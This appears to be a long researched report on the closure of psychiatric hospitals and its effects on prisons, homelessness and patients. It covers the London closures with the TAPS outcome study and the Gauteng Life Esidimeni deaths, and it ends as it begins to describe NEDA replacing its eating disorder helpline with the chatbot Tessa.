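For 1950 to 1980, Raphael and Stoll compared four censuses and found no evidence that any group had moved from mental hospitals to prisons and jails. They needed a different method for the later period because the census stopped separating hospital patients from prisoners after 1980. In their slides (Raphael and Stoll, 2016), they assumed that mental hospitals were empty by 2000, so each group's fall in hospitalization equaled its 1980 hospitalization rate. They calculated the change in incarceration by subtracting the group's 1980 incarceration rate from its total institutionalization rate in 2000. This introduces only a small error, since about 60,000 people were in mental hospitals in 2000 and about two million were in prisons and jails.

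Before estimating the transfer rate, they worked out the most that the closures could explain. The incarceration rate was 326 per 100,000 adults in 1980. For 2000, they used the institutionalization rate as a proxy, which was 1,309 per 100,000. They then calculated what the 2000 rate would have been without the closures, under different assumptions.

| Assumed transfer | Rate in 2000 without the closures | Share of growth since 1980 due to the closures |
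|---|---|---|
| One extra inmate per lost patient | 1,180 | 13% |
| One per two lost patients | 1,244 | 7% |
| One per four lost patients | 1,277 | 3% |

Even a one-for-one transfer would therefore explain only 13% of the growth, or about 144,000 inmates. Raphael and Stoll estimated lower transfer rates from the data. They attribute 4% to 7% of the growth between 1980 and 2000 to deinstitutionalization, or 40,000 to 72,000 inmates who would once have been in a mental hospital. That is roughly one extra inmate for every two to four patients the hospitals lost. The transfer rate was higher for men than for women, and highest for white men.

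The hospitals and the prisons held different people, which is one reason to rule out a one-for-one transfer between them. In the six states that Steadman and colleagues studied, men entering mental hospitals in 1968 were on average 39 years old, and 82% were white. Men entering prison were on average 29, and 58% were white. The hospitals also housed many women, whereas 96% of American prisoners were men.

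The mismatch is clearest among black men. Between 1980 and 2000 their incarceration rate rose by at least 2,100 per 100,000 in every age group, and by almost 8,800 in one. In 1980 no age group of black men had more than 488 hospital patients per 100,000. Even if every patient had gone to prison, the closures could have accounted for only a fraction of the increase.

The timing does not match either. About 92% of the growth in incarceration between 1950 and 2000 came after 1980, when the hospitals had already lost three-quarters of their residents. Raphael and Stoll suggest that a transfer might still appear late because states discharged some kinds of patient earlier than others, and those who remained until the 1980s may have been at greater risk of arrest. These later patients also came out when courts were handing down harsher sentences.

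Raphael and Stoll acknowledge a weakness in the estimate. Growth in prisons may also cause hospitals to shrink, as when a state short of money spends on prisons and cuts its mental health budget. Tougher criminal policy can also send people to prison who would otherwise have gone to hospital. In both cases, imprisonment would rise as hospitalization fell, even though the closures had not caused the imprisonment.

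Closing the hospitals did little to cause mass imprisonment, but it looks far more important for mental health care, because it may have put these 40,000 to 72,000 very ill people behind bars. Raphael and Stoll estimate that 277,000 inmates had a severe mental illness in 2000, so 14% to 26% of them would have been in hospital under the old policy.

### The dispute over jails, and the role of the police

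Some psychiatrists think the link is much stronger. Psychiatric News' *Signs of Problems With Access*, a 2019 opinion article, argues that people with serious mental illness end up in jails and prisons because the country has too few psychiatric beds, and puts the accepted minimum at 50 to 60 beds per 100,000 people. It says 35% to 45% of inmates have serious mental illness, while Raphael and Stoll's figures imply about 14%. Different definitions may explain part of that gap. Given the gap, a high count of ill prisoners cannot establish how many are in prison because of the closures.

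Qasim and Leontieva (2025), in *Homelessness and Severe Mental Illness*, also support the Penrose hypothesis. They cite a 2013 study of Pennsylvania that attributed 6.8% of the year-to-year variation in the incarceration rate to the loss of psychiatric beds, after allowing for unemployment and population growth. It put the cost at $82.3 million a year. Although the 6.8% resembles Raphael and Stoll's upper estimate, it instead measures how closely yearly changes in one state's incarceration rate tracked the number of beds. The study did not allow for other influences, such as changes in sentencing.

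*Transition of Mental Health Services from Institutional to Community-Based Care Abroad* cites studies from Latin America and Korea that found higher crime rates after deinstitutionalization, but these results are hard to interpret because services differ so much between countries.

Critics of the claim that closing psychiatric wards filled the jails also reject reopening the wards as a way to empty them. Open Oregon's *Mental Disorders Post-Deinstitutionalization*, a textbook chapter that draws on a 2011 paper by Prins, argues that putting more people in psychiatric hospitals would be very expensive and would not significantly reduce the number of people with mental disorders in the criminal justice system. It argues that housing and other support in the community would do far more to keep people out of that system.

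Raphael and Stoll's estimate fits the first half of this argument, because it implies that 74% to 86% of severely ill inmates would not have been in hospital under the old policy. A Canadian trial that Qasim and Leontieva cite gives some support to the second half. Researchers randomly assigned 197 people with high needs to supportive housing or the usual services, and arrests fell more in the housing group. The trial was small, and the size of the effect is uncertain.

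Someone can doubt that patients moved from psychiatric hospitals to jails and prisons and still think there are too few beds. Mundt and colleagues list a 2011 paper by Prins among those calling for more acute beds because some severely ill people still need them. In *Why Prisons Are Not “The New Asylums”*, Ben-Moshe (2017) accepts that disabled people are heavily over-represented in jails and prisons, but cautions against treating these institutions as the successors to asylums.

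Glied and Frank (2009) estimated that at least 7% of Americans with serious and persistent mental illness are in jail or prison each year, and attributed this to the continued rise in incarceration. *The interRAI Suite of Mental Health Assessment Instruments* (Hirdes, van Everdingen and colleagues, 2020) describes the police as the first line of contact for many people with mental illness, often because of drug use or poor impulse control. Officers therefore do some of the work of a crisis service, and the police budget covers the cost.

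### Homelessness and the price of a room

In the 1980s, estimates of the number of homeless Americans ranged from 200,000 to more than two million. Most of the smaller studies found significant psychiatric symptoms in a quarter to a half of homeless people, and between 11% and 33% said they had been in a psychiatric hospital. In Chicago, one in four homeless people reported a hospital stay of more than 48 hours.

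A two-day stay is much shorter than the years that patients used to spend in state hospitals. Mechanic and Rochefort point out that such studies are too imprecise to identify who would have been a long-term patient under the old policy. Losing a home can also cause symptoms such as depression, so counting symptoms among homeless people does not show what made them homeless.

The timing suggests that housing and income played a part, as well as the closures. The hospitals lost most of their patients between 1965 and 1980, when federal benefits and subsidized housing were expanding. During the 1980s the federal government cut housing subsidies, which made cheap homes very hard to find in many cities. It also reviewed the disability rolls, and large numbers of mentally ill people lost their benefits, though courts later restored benefits to many of them. By then Medicaid covered only about two-fifths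 of the poor. A man who left the hospital in 1974 and rented a cheap room with his disability payment could have lost both ten years later, even though his illness had not changed.

When cheap rooms run short, mentally ill people are likely to be among the first to go without. Many find it hard to apply for benefits, and they face more stigma than other claimants, such as poor elderly people. A housing shortage can therefore fill the shelters with mentally ill people even if no hospital closes. The closures still mattered, because a patient in a state hospital had a bed regardless of rents. Mechanic and Rochefort treated deinstitutionalization as one of many interacting causes of homelessness and found little evidence that it was the main one.

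Housing does not solve the problem for everyone, and cheaper rents would have made little difference for a small group of patients. Qasim and Leontieva cite a study of Housing First, an approach that gives homeless people an apartment without requiring them to accept treatment, in which about 13% of participants still had unstable housing. Psychotic disorders were more common among them. Qasim and Leontieva also describe a 59-year-old woman with schizophrenia who came to an emergency department in New York State covered in filth, two days after leaving a state hospital. She had been in hospital more than 18 times before, and had lost places in group homes, single rooms and supported apartments because she could not keep herself clean or get along with other residents. Her doctors sent her back to a long-term state hospital.

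### People who left and people who never entered

People who argue about the failure of hospital closures often confuse two generations of patients. The patients whom states discharged in the 1960s and 1970s were often middle-aged or old, and many adapted well when they got enough help. Grob describes a programme in Vermont that began in the late 1950s with 269 of the most disabled patients in the state hospital, who had been ill for 16 years on average. A team prepared them for discharge, set up halfway houses and clinics, found jobs for them and put them in touch with people who could support them. Follow-up over the next 25 years indicated that about two-thirds could live in the community if they had adequate care and somewhere suitable to live during the transition.

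The mentally ill people most visible on the streets after 1970 were largely young. Americans had more than 59 million babies between 1946 and 1960, and as these children reached their twenties, the age of highest risk for schizophrenia, the number of new cases rose. These patients were the first generation of mentally ill people to grow up largely outside hospitals. Many used drugs or alcohol, moved often and refused treatment. Grob calls deinstitutionalization "largely irrelevant" to many of them, because they had never lived in an institution for long.

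That is right about release but less so about diversion. In an earlier decade, some of these young people would have spent years in a state hospital, so the policy changed their lives even though they were never discharged from one. Whether it harmed them depends on what care they got instead, which for many was a short admission followed by little or nothing.

This difference also helps reconcile the research on prisons. Steadman and colleagues looked for prisoners with a record of hospital care, so they would have missed men whom no state hospital had ever admitted. Raphael and Stoll compared whole population groups, which could include people who had never been patients. They found a transfer only after 1980, when this younger generation had reached adulthood.

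### Why no one saw the full cost

The evidence is strongest for nursing homes, where Medicaid payments were associated with hospital declines, and for the gains of long-stay patients who received proper support. It is fairly clear that the closures account for only a small part of the growth in prisons. Researchers still disagree about how many severely ill prisoners would otherwise have been in hospital and how much 1980s homelessness the closures caused. There is good reason to think the burden on families and the police grew, but there is no reliable national figure.

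The costs were hard to track partly because they moved into budgets that nobody had set up to record them. Social Security, Medicaid, food stamps, public housing and sometimes a county jail now covered what a state hospital had paid for out of one account, and all of them served many other people too. Grob notes that the benefit system and the mental health system often had no formal links, so nobody was responsible for adding up what a former patient cost.

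The state mental health agencies' accounts were also misleading, because they left out the billions that Medicaid paid to nursing homes for mentally ill residents. A state could see what it saved by closing a ward, but part of the cost fell on the federal government, the counties and patients' relatives.

Spreading the costs also brought in federal money that the states had not been spending, and Grob credits the federal programmes with allowing a large share of severely ill people to live in the community more or less successfully. But these people had become easy to overlook as a group. A comprehensive evaluation of the American welfare system, sponsored by the Ford Foundation in 1989, did not list the mentally ill among the populations of concern.

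## London: two hospitals closed with replacement homes ready

The health authority that closed two large psychiatric hospitals in London also paid researchers to follow the patients and add up the cost of their care across every budget. On 25 July 1983 the North East Thames Regional Health Authority, which oversaw National Health Service (NHS) care for about four million people, announced that it would close Claybury Hospital and most of Friern Hospital within ten years. Friern had opened in 1851 as the largest mental hospital in Europe. It held 2,500 patients in the 1940s, according to *The most important things I have learnt in my career* by Julian Leff, a psychiatrist who worked there. By the mid-1980s Friern had 945 beds and Claybury had 878.

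*Community mental health services* (Beecham, 1996), a doctoral thesis on the economics of such closures, records that Friern's staff replied to the plan with a lengthy critique. Feasibility studies at both hospitals concluded that the districts could replace the services, but only with extra money. The authority then decided that patients who still needed shelter must get it in a form no worse than the hospital, and that it would keep both hospitals viable until the last patients left.

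Each of the eight health districts that used the hospitals had to plan its own admission wards, homes, day activities and community teams. Haringey, for example, agreed to provide 420 places for long-stay patients. The authority let the districts design their services but checked that none of them took only the least disabled patients.

### How the money followed the patients

Unlike most American states, North East Thames moved money into community services as patients left hospital, through a payment called a dowry. Finance staff calculated it by dividing a hospital's yearly running costs by its number of patients or beds. At Friern, this came to £14,000 in 1989. When a district opened a new permanent place and took over responsibility for a patient, that sum moved from the hospital's budget to the district's and stayed there in later years.

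Suppose a district had agreed to take ten Friern patients. At the start of the financial year it received £140,000 on paper, so it knew how much to plan for. If four of the ten had moved by 30 September, the district kept £56,000 and the other £84,000 went back to the hospital for the six still there. A patient who moved in October brought the district no money until the next financial year.

The dowry was an average amount, and districts did not have to spend it on the patient it came with. They could spend less on someone in a flat with a visiting worker and more on someone who needed nurses day and night. If a patient died, the district kept the money and could offer the place to someone else.

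When one patient leaves, a hospital saves less than £14,000 because it still has to heat the ward and pay the night nurse. As *Mental health policy and economics in Britain* explains, real savings come only when whole wards or hospitals close, and until then the cost per remaining patient rises. The authority therefore used separate funds, including one-off bridging grants, to pay for double running, the period when both services were open. The districts that ran the hospitals could ask for an extra 15% if they lost dowries before they made the matching savings, and another fund helped maintain standards on the remaining wards. A reserve paid for unusually expensive care, and £50 million was available for buildings.

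Other parts of England also used dowries, and a health minister described the system to Parliament in 1991 (Hansard, *HC Deb 14 February 1991 vol 185 c556W*). The terms varied a great deal, and some regions passed on only part of the average cost. In one region, a very cheap hospital had to pay dowries based on the average cost of more expensive hospitals, and risked running out of money for its remaining patients. Beecham judged the North East Thames arrangements among the most generous in England, so the results there show what a well-funded closure can achieve but are a weaker guide to a typical one.

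The new homes still relied on the hospitals they were meant to replace. Because the authority paid for places, districts concentrated on housing and had little incentive to provide anything else. Nearly a fifth of the early leavers went back to their old hospital for day services, and 27 of the first 145 worked in its workshops, most for no more than £7 a week. Some also went back to see friends.

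### What happened to the people who left

The Team for the Assessment of Psychiatric Services (TAPS), which Leff led, began work in 1985. It studied patients who had been in hospital for more than a year and did not have dementia. On average, the first 145 leavers whose care Beecham costed were 60 years old and had spent 19 years in hospital.

*Quality of life of long-stay patients discharged from two psychiatric institutions* compares the first-year outcomes of 494 people who left with those of 279 who stayed, matched for age, sex, diagnosis and length of stay. The two groups had similar death rates, and leaving had no adverse effect on mental state or social behaviour. The match was imperfect because the hospitals discharged the most able patients first. The five-year results mainly compare patients' condition with what it was before they left.

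The one-year figures below are from *Team for the Assessment of Psychiatric Services (TAPS) Project 33*. Most of the five-year figures are from *The TAPS Project* (Leff, Trieman and colleagues, 2000), and the number of deaths is from *Long-stay patients discharged from psychiatric hospitals*. The one-year and five-year figures do not cover exactly the same patients, so the number of homeless people can be lower at five years than at one year.

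| Outcome | One year (737 people discharged) | Five years (670 people discharged) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 24, including 2 suicides | 126 |
| Presumed homeless | 7 | 4 |
| Imprisoned | 2 | 3, for assaults on the public |
| Psychiatric symptoms | Very little change | No overall change |
| Wanted to stay in their present home | Over 80% | 84% |
| Returned to hospital | Not given | 38% at least once |

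Nearly 80% of the patients moved to staffed houses with an average of eight residents, and after five years two-thirds were still in the same home. The houses had ten rules on average, compared with 26 on the hospital wards. Leff and colleagues found that the move had not raised the rate of death or suicide, and the deaths that occurred reflect the patients' age. Thirteen patients, about 2% of the group, committed assaults over the five years, including an attempted murder and three sexual assaults.

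Patients made more friends and had more people to confide in, although contact with relatives declined in the first year. Most still led what Leff and colleagues call "impoverished social lives". When another hospital closed in south London, the team tried to improve this by running an education campaign for the neighbours of one staffed home, but not for those of a second. Some neighbours of the first home visited the patients and invited them round, and the patients' social networks grew, but none of this happened at the second home.

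A later paper, *Factors Associated with Length of Stay in Psychiatric Inpatient Services in London*, criticizes the study for following up only 53% of the sample at five years. The TAPS researchers report data on 523 people, which is 97% of the survivors, or 78% of the original 670 if the dead are counted as missing. The 53% may refer to completed interviews, since many patients were reluctant to answer questions about their social lives. The evidence on homelessness and death is therefore stronger than the evidence on friendship.

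### Why the early results looked too good

Leff, Thornicroft and colleagues found that negative symptoms, such as apathy and withdrawal, improved between the first and fifth years in the first group of 114 patients who left. There was no such improvement across all 670 patients.

Costs changed in the same way. Beecham estimated that care for the first 145 people to leave cost £273 a week, about a sixth less than the £330 or so for a comparable hospital ward. But those who left later needed more help. At 1997–98 prices, care in the year after discharge cost an average of £347 a week for people who left in the first year of the closures and £819 for those who left in the eighth. In *Costing care in hospital and in the community* (1997), Beecham, Hallam and colleagues included the last people to leave and found that community care cost slightly more than the hospitals had. Leff and colleagues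 still considered it better value, because patients had a better life for about the same money. An authority that budgeted from the first two years' results would have been badly short of money by the end.

Over the study, the NHS share of the cost fell from 61% to 54%, while patients' own contributions, nearly all from social security benefits, rose from 25% to 35%. Leff and colleagues suspected that the NHS had diverted some of its savings away from mental health.

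### The patients no ordinary home would take

Shortly before Friern closed in 1993, staff identified 72 patients as too disturbed or disturbing to others for an ordinary staffed home. Most had schizophrenia, and about half had recently been aggressive. They were younger than the other long-stay patients, with an average age of 45, and had been in hospital for an average of three years. In *Long-term outcome of long-stay psychiatric in-patients*, Trieman and Leff (2002) followed them separately from the other 670 patients.

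These patients moved to four specialized units, three of them on hospital sites. The fourth was a converted Victorian house with 20 places in a pleasant residential area. It had 1.7 full-time nursing staff per patient, as did a group of three purpose-built houses in the grounds of a small psychiatric hospital. The other two units were a rehabilitation unit in a general hospital and a more traditional ward nearby, which had one member of staff per patient and offered little active rehabilitation. Care in the four units cost an average of £1,158 per patient per week.

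After one year the spending had achieved little, and only four patients had moved to ordinary homes. By the fifth year, among the 61 who were still alive, the number of serious behaviour problems had fallen from 130 to 60, and the share who were physically aggressive had dropped from 47% to 7%. They also managed everyday tasks better, but their delusions and hallucinations had not improved and their negative symptoms were worse. Twenty-nine people, or 40% of the original group, had moved out, mostly to residential care homes. The average weekly cost of care for the group had fallen by 14%.

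Trieman and Leff credit rehabilitation. That is plausible, but the study had no comparison group. One unit offered little rehabilitation, yet the share of patients who moved out did not differ significantly between the units. Time and a calmer setting may also have helped. The patients had somewhere to live while they slowly improved, and none lost touch with services. Reviewers could easily have judged the units an expensive failure after 12 months.

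### Pressure on the acute wards

The closure went worst for people who needed a short admission in a crisis. The plan moved admission wards from Friern to general hospitals and cut the number of beds. After Friern closed, duty psychiatrists saw significantly more people who needed admission but could not be found a bed, and more patients went to private hospitals. The service soon fell into crisis, and managers had to reverse the cut. Patients had also preferred Friern's admission wards, with their large grounds, to noisy units on busy streets.

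Admission wards were overfull across the country, so Leff and colleagues could not tell how much of the local overcrowding came from the closure, but some of it clearly did. At the five-year follow-up, a tenth of the former long-stay patients were in hospital, and the researchers calculated that every 100 people discharged would need nine or ten beds. For 670 people that is at least 60 beds, which the planners seem not to have allowed for. The districts had also failed to replace Friern's rehabilitation wards, so some patients stayed on admission wards for months.

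The main limit of the TAPS study is that it followed people who already lived in the hospitals, so it cannot show what happened to those who became ill after the hospitals closed. Friern and Claybury had kept gaining new long-stay patients while they were open, and these patients made up a third of the 670 people discharged. Later patients like them had no long-stay ward to go to. *Delayed discharges in an urban in-patient mental health service in England* describes people who had repeated long stays on acute wards, with only brief periods at home between them. It contrasts them with the 72 Friern patients, many of whom had recovered enough to leave once they had the right setting.

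### Other closures, and Italy's national law

London's results for long-stay patients broadly match those elsewhere. *Mental health supported accommodation services* (McPherson, Krotofil and Killaspy, 2018) reviewed 35 papers on people resettled from large mental hospitals and excluded seven for low quality. In the rest, symptoms generally improved or stayed the same. In most of the studies that reported readmissions, 35% to 87% of people returned to hospital at least once over four to ten years, so London's 38% over five years was near the low end. Most studies found no change in quality of life, whereas the TAPS team thought it had greatly improved. People who moved to more restrictive places, such as psychiatric nursing homes, tended to do worse, and some deteriorated.

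Another review, *The Effectiveness of Mental Health Rehabilitation Services*, covers 18 studies of hospital closures and also found that most patients remained stable. Only one of the studies assigned patients at random, and their quality was generally low. Both reviews mainly concern people who moved into supported housing or specialist community services, so they are weak evidence that patients remain stable when a closure provides neither.

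Italy tried to close its mental hospitals through a single national law, Law 180 of 1978, which barred new admissions and called for community services instead. Regions built these services at very different speeds, and the last long-stay patients left only around 2000. Many reformers regard Trieste's service as the strongest. The psychiatrist Franco Basaglia had begun opening up the city's hospital in 1971, seven years before the law. *Putting mental health deinstitutionalisation back on track* (Sá-Fernandes, Sacchetto and colleagues, 2025) cites Trieste and South Verona as successes, with local centres that offered day care, crisis help and home visits, and teams that stayed with patients over time. Preparation also made a difference within a single hospital in Como. *Clinical and Social Outcomes five years after closing a mental hospital* (Mastroeni, Bellotti and colleagues, 2005) followed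 149 residents and found that most came to no major harm. Those who had six months of intensive rehabilitation before they left were less disabled throughout the next five years than those who had only routine care.

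## Gauteng: the Life Esidimeni transfers of 2016

Officials in Gauteng, the South African province that includes Johannesburg and Pretoria, fixed an end date before looking for places for patients to live. London's health authority had kept both hospitals running until the last long-stay patients had somewhere to go. Between April and June 2016, Gauteng's health department moved about 1,371 people with chronic mental illness out of homes run by a private company, Life Healthcare Esidimeni. Many went to small charities that had no valid licence to look after them, and at least 141 people died.

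According to *Life Esidimeni Inquest*, Judge Mmonoa Teffo's (2024) High Court judgment on the deaths, the province had paid Life Esidimeni for long-term psychiatric care since 1970. The company provided 2,260 beds at five sites. Many residents were "assisted" patients, the legal term for people who accept treatment but are too ill or disabled to make an informed decision about it.

### From a slow plan to a fast one

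South Africa's national mental health policy for 2013 to 2020 favoured community care, but only "with adequate provision made for community services". In 2014 Gauteng's health department planned to remove 200 Life Esidimeni beds a year, and the company agreed. Under this plan, about 1,400 patients would have left by 2020.

In February 2015 Qedani Mahlangu, the provincial minister for health, told the company that the whole contract would end in March 2016 because the department was short of money. In its formal notice that October, the department added that it wanted to follow World Health Organization advice on integrating patients into the community, and to move them closer to home. The department later extended the contract by three months, to 30 June 2016.

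The fullest account of what followed is Malegapuru Makgoba's *The Report into the Circumstances Surrounding the Deaths of Mentally Ill Patients* (2017). Makgoba was the Health Ombud, who investigates complaints about South African health services. In the year to March 2016, about 13 patients a month left Life Esidimeni. Over the next three months the average was 457, and in May alone the department moved 817 people. It called the programme the Marathon Project.

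The case that the transfers would save money was weak. SECTION27, a legal advocacy group that represented many of the families, told Makgoba that an acute bed in the province's own hospitals cost 60% more than a place at Life Esidimeni, so any patient who ended up in one would cost more than before. A charity could be cheaper for the department, but district health officials said the subsidy did not cover a charity's cost of caring for a patient. Part of any saving would therefore have come from the charities' own money.

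Barney Selebano, the head of the health department, told Makgoba that the province could have bought Life Esidimeni's facilities and had the money to do so. The company's staff confirmed that it had offered to sell. Mahlangu denied that there was a budget for this, and said the department had planned to renovate old government buildings because Life Esidimeni's care was poor. The relatives whom Makgoba interviewed had been happy with that care, although seeing what came afterwards may have improved their opinion of it. Even if the care was poor, that would have justified moving people only to somewhere better.

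### Warnings, promises and the courts

None of the people Makgoba interviewed supported the speed of the move, and some of the department's own managers had opposed it at the time. The project manager, Mr Mosenogi, discovered that the plan's 2,000 beds were a projection and that nobody had found actual beds. After two angry meetings with families, Mosenogi and Selebano concluded that a rapid closure was wrong. They suggested taking over one of the company's sites and spreading the transfers over a year. Mosenogi emailed these concerns to Mahlangu.

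Clinicians objected too. Staff at Life Esidimeni thought the transfers needed at least five years. One psychiatrist called the plan "madness" and resigned. In a memo to Makgabo Manamela, the province's director of mental health, copied to Mahlangu and Selebano, others predicted much of what later happened, including relapses and poor care at the charities.

Mahlangu said in her defence that the decision had been collective, that the psychiatrists' society had sent its concerns to her officials and not to her, and that no psychiatrist had raised them in her meetings. Officials said people had been afraid to disagree, and many said she had called the decision final. Both accounts could be partly true, since staff who fear a minister will raise few objections with her.

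The South African Depression and Anxiety Group (SADAG), a patients' organization, asked a court to appoint a curator to protect the patients' interests. The department opposed the application, then settled before the hearing by agreeing to consult SADAG before discharging any more patients. Teffo found that officials went ahead with discharges without consulting it.

Precious Matsoso, the most senior civil servant in the national health department, had persuaded SECTION27 not to insist on a court order because Selebano had assured her that a plan was ready. She repeatedly told Makgoba that she regretted this, because she was convinced an order would have changed the outcome. In March 2016 she learned from a headline that the province had won a court case against the civil society groups.

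The department had assured the court that the transfers would not compromise patients' health. The Life Esidimeni psychiatrists who stayed on said in sworn statements that, despite their doubts, they had trusted the assurance that patients would go somewhere better. They had no way of checking, because the department had turned down Life Esidimeni's offer to assess the charities.

### Places that nobody had checked

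The contract had an end date and officials had no beds for the patients, so they had to create places quickly. They asked existing charities to expand and encouraged new ones to open, some of which had no premises. Teffo found that no one properly assessed whether the charities were ready, and that the department issued licences without inspections.

Makgoba found the licences of all 27 charities invalid. Manamela, who had signed them, admitted she had no written authority to do so. Selebano insisted the documents were only certificates until Makgoba showed him one with the word "License" on it. An improper signature doesn't harm a patient by itself, and 11 charities had no deaths. But a proper licensing process would have required someone to visit the other 16 before patients arrived.

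A visitor would have found obvious mismatches between the charities and their patients. Precious Angels, which took over two houses in Pretoria, had experience only with children who had severe intellectual disabilities. Ubuhle Benkosi had intended to look after orphans, and Rebafenyi had worked on women's empowerment. Some charities received more patients than they had agreed to take, or men when they expected women. Clinical teams had matched some patients to specific places, but Manamela changed some of these placements. To make room for Life Esidimeni patients at a state centre in Cullinan, the department also moved people who had lived there for years into charities.

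Then the department paid the charities three or four months late. Staff resigned, and some homes struggled to buy food. Members of Manamela's team told Makgoba that hunger and cold could have contributed to the deaths at Precious Angels. They also said Manamela had known about the food shortage at another charity, Tshepong.

The transfers were degrading. Some charities came to collect patients in open pickup trucks. Witnesses compared the way other charities chose patients to a cattle auction. Staff tied some frail patients in place with bed sheets because there were no wheelchairs.

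Much of Life Esidimeni's information about its patients did not go with them. The charities Makgoba's team interviewed had received only a short profile and a treatment chart for each person, and some patients arrived elsewhere with no file, identity document or medicine. In the Pretoria district, clinics renewed prescriptions every 14 days, but nobody told the charities, so a patient could run out of medication before staff knew to collect more. One man went two weeks without medication. Such a gap can cause seizures in a patient with epilepsy.

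### How the death count rose

On 13 September 2016 Mahlangu told the provincial legislature that 36 patients had died. Makgoba later established that 77 had died by then. Asked for the total in late 2016, Selebano thought it was somewhat above 40, and Manamela settled on 48.

| When | Who counted | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 13 September 2016 | Mahlangu | 36 |
| Late September 2016 | The national minister's advisory committee | 66 |
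| Late 2016 | Manamela | 48 |
| February 2017 | Makgoba | 94, as a provisional figure |
| March 2018 | Arbitration | 144 |
| July 2024 | Inquest | 141 |

The figure of 144 comes from The Citizen's *Government ordered to pay R1,2 million to Life Esidimeni families*. The counts differ partly because they cover different groups. Selebano said the department had counted only former Life Esidimeni patients, and Mahlangu's figure left out deaths in state hospitals. Makgoba's 94 included 13 people who had not come from Life Esidimeni, but the other 81 are still far more than any of the three officials knew about.

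Families often knew no more than the department did. Freddie Collitz, a 61-year-old man with depression, went to a home called Mosego. His wife Marie visited on 7 August 2016 and found him with a head wound and blisters around his ankles. The carers were giving him one kind of pill and told her they knew nothing about any others. He died about two hours after she saw him, but when she phoned that evening, staff said he was asleep.

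Another patient, Charity Ratsotso, died on 11 July 2016. The family found out on 20 December, when a relative came to visit, according to Sowetan's *Death hidden for five months* (2017). The body had been in a government mortuary with other unidentified bodies. In February 2017 police were still trying to identify 19 of the dead, according to SAnews' *Government implementing Life Esidimeni recommendations* (2017). SECTION27's *Life Esidimeni*, a history of the case, says the whereabouts of 44 transferred patients remain uncertain.

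Nobody kept a running total of the deaths, so nothing prompted the department to act while people were dying. Help came after the figure of 36 deaths caused a public outcry. The national minister sent the advisory committee to inspect the homes, and the authorities immediately closed one where 18 people had died. They later closed four more.

### What the patients died of

Most of the death certificates gave natural causes. Teffo found that in most cases the body was buried or disposed of without further investigation. Even when pathologists did a post-mortem, they usually recorded a natural death because they had not heard of the Marathon Project.

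Makgoba rejected that description. The recorded causes of death included seizures, dehydration, pneumonia and cardiac arrest. Some patients were found dead in the morning after nobody had checked on them overnight. One 50-year-old woman had malnutrition, dehydration and gangrene, according to The Citizen's *Former Health MEC Qedani Mahlangu responsible for Life Esidimeni, court rules*.

Selebano pointed out that people with chronic mental illness die earlier than others. Manamela denied that the placements had caused the deaths and blamed winter's effect on vulnerable patients. Makgoba accepted that some of these patients would have died anyway. But of the 81 dead who had come from Life Esidimeni, 77 died at charities and four in hospitals. Makgoba calculated that the death rate at the charities was about seven times the rate in the hospitals. The company's staff said they had sent the very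 frail and sick to hospitals, though some frail patients whom they judged stable went to charities. If that is right, patients at the charities died at a much higher rate even though they were healthier as a group when they were transferred.

The deaths were also concentrated in a few places. Five groups of homes, one of which included the state centre at Cullinan, accounted for 75 of the 94. Some homes may have had no deaths because they took few patients, but death rates differed too. Makgoba classed the rates at eight charities as average and those at another eight as excessive. Moving to a charity was much more dangerous in some places than in others, as one would expect if conditions at the charities were killing people.

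### Compensation and the question of blame

Makgoba's report came out on 1 February 2017 and called for disciplinary action against Selebano and Manamela and an end to the Marathon Project. Mahlangu resigned but denied responsibility in a statement that SECTION27 (2017) criticized. *Final report into the Circumstances surrounding the deaths of mentally ill patients*, a summary from the health standards office (OHSC), lists the speed of the transfers and the promises to families and the court among the negligent or reckless acts. In March the government began moving survivors to safer facilities. Manamela appealed against the findings and lost.

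The families' claims went to arbitration under Dikgang Moseneke, a retired deputy chief justice, who heard 60 witnesses over 45 days. The state admitted liability. According to the Helen Suzman Foundation's *The Life Esidimeni Arbitration*, the state disputed whether the claimants could also receive damages for breaches of their constitutional rights.

On 19 March 2018, Moseneke awarded each claimant R1.2 million: R180,000 for shock and trauma, R20,000 towards a funeral, and R1 million for the constitutional breaches. He also ordered counselling, a monument, and a recovery plan with progress reports every six months. News24's *Govt must pay more than R1m each to Life Esidimeni families* (2018) quotes his finding that the decision to move the patients was "irrational and unconstitutional".

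Holding individuals to account took much longer. A month before the award, a lawyer at the arbitration counted three resignations, six final warnings and no criminal charges, according to the transcript in Bhekisisa's *Life Esidimeni Arbitration* (2018). Prosecutors at first declined to bring a case and recommended an inquest, which opened in July 2021.

Three years later Teffo found that Mahlangu and Manamela had negligently caused nine deaths, including Ratsotso's. The Citizen reports that Teffo could not reach a conclusion about deaths for which there had been no autopsy, which partly explains the small number. The failure to investigate in 2016 therefore also limited what a court could establish in 2024.

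In August 2025 prosecutors told the families that a legal opinion recommended charging Mahlangu and Manamela over only two deaths, those of Terence Chaba and Virginia Machpelah. Stevenson (2025), a lawyer for the families, argued that the evidence was strong enough for a conviction, but acknowledged that a criminal court would need proof beyond reasonable doubt that the two officials had caused the deaths. Neither the arbitration nor the inquest had to meet that standard. On 13 April 2026 the National Prosecuting Authority announced in *Outcome of the Life Esidimeni Tragedy Inquest and Decision to Prosecute* that it would prosecute. It expected the charges to include culpable homicide, the South African offence of negligent killing, but did not name the accused or set a court date.

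## An eating disorder helpline and the chatbot Tessa

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), the largest American nonprofit in its field, promoted a chatbot called Tessa as it closed its human helpline in 2023. NEDA had better grounds for confidence in Tessa than Gauteng's health department had in its charities, since the department had no evidence that they could look after the patients it sent them. Tessa had helped participants in a randomized trial, but the trial tested it on women who did not yet have an eating disorder, and for a job the helpline did not do.

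### An overloaded helpline

NEDA opened the helpline in 1999, and people could reach it by phone, text or online chat. It received 69,718 requests for help in 2022, according to Gizmodo's *Eating Disorder Helpline to Replace Human Staff With AI Chatbot*. WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*, an NPR report, gives NEDA's staffing figures as five or six paid staff, two supervisors, and 90 to 165 volunteers at any one time. Other reports give about 200 volunteers.

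Abbie Harper, one of the paid staff, described the work in Labor Notes' *A Union Busting Chatbot?* (2023). Harper and her colleagues trained and supervised the volunteers, monitored every emergency, and took over the conversation if necessary. Many of the people who answered the helpline had recovered from eating disorders.

NEDA regarded the helpline as a source of information and referrals, but people also used it when they had nobody else to talk to. One volunteer told NPR about a suicidal 11-year-old girl whose parents had told her they did not believe in eating disorders. Contacts more than doubled during the pandemic, and Harper wrote that those involving suicide, self-harm or child protection nearly tripled.

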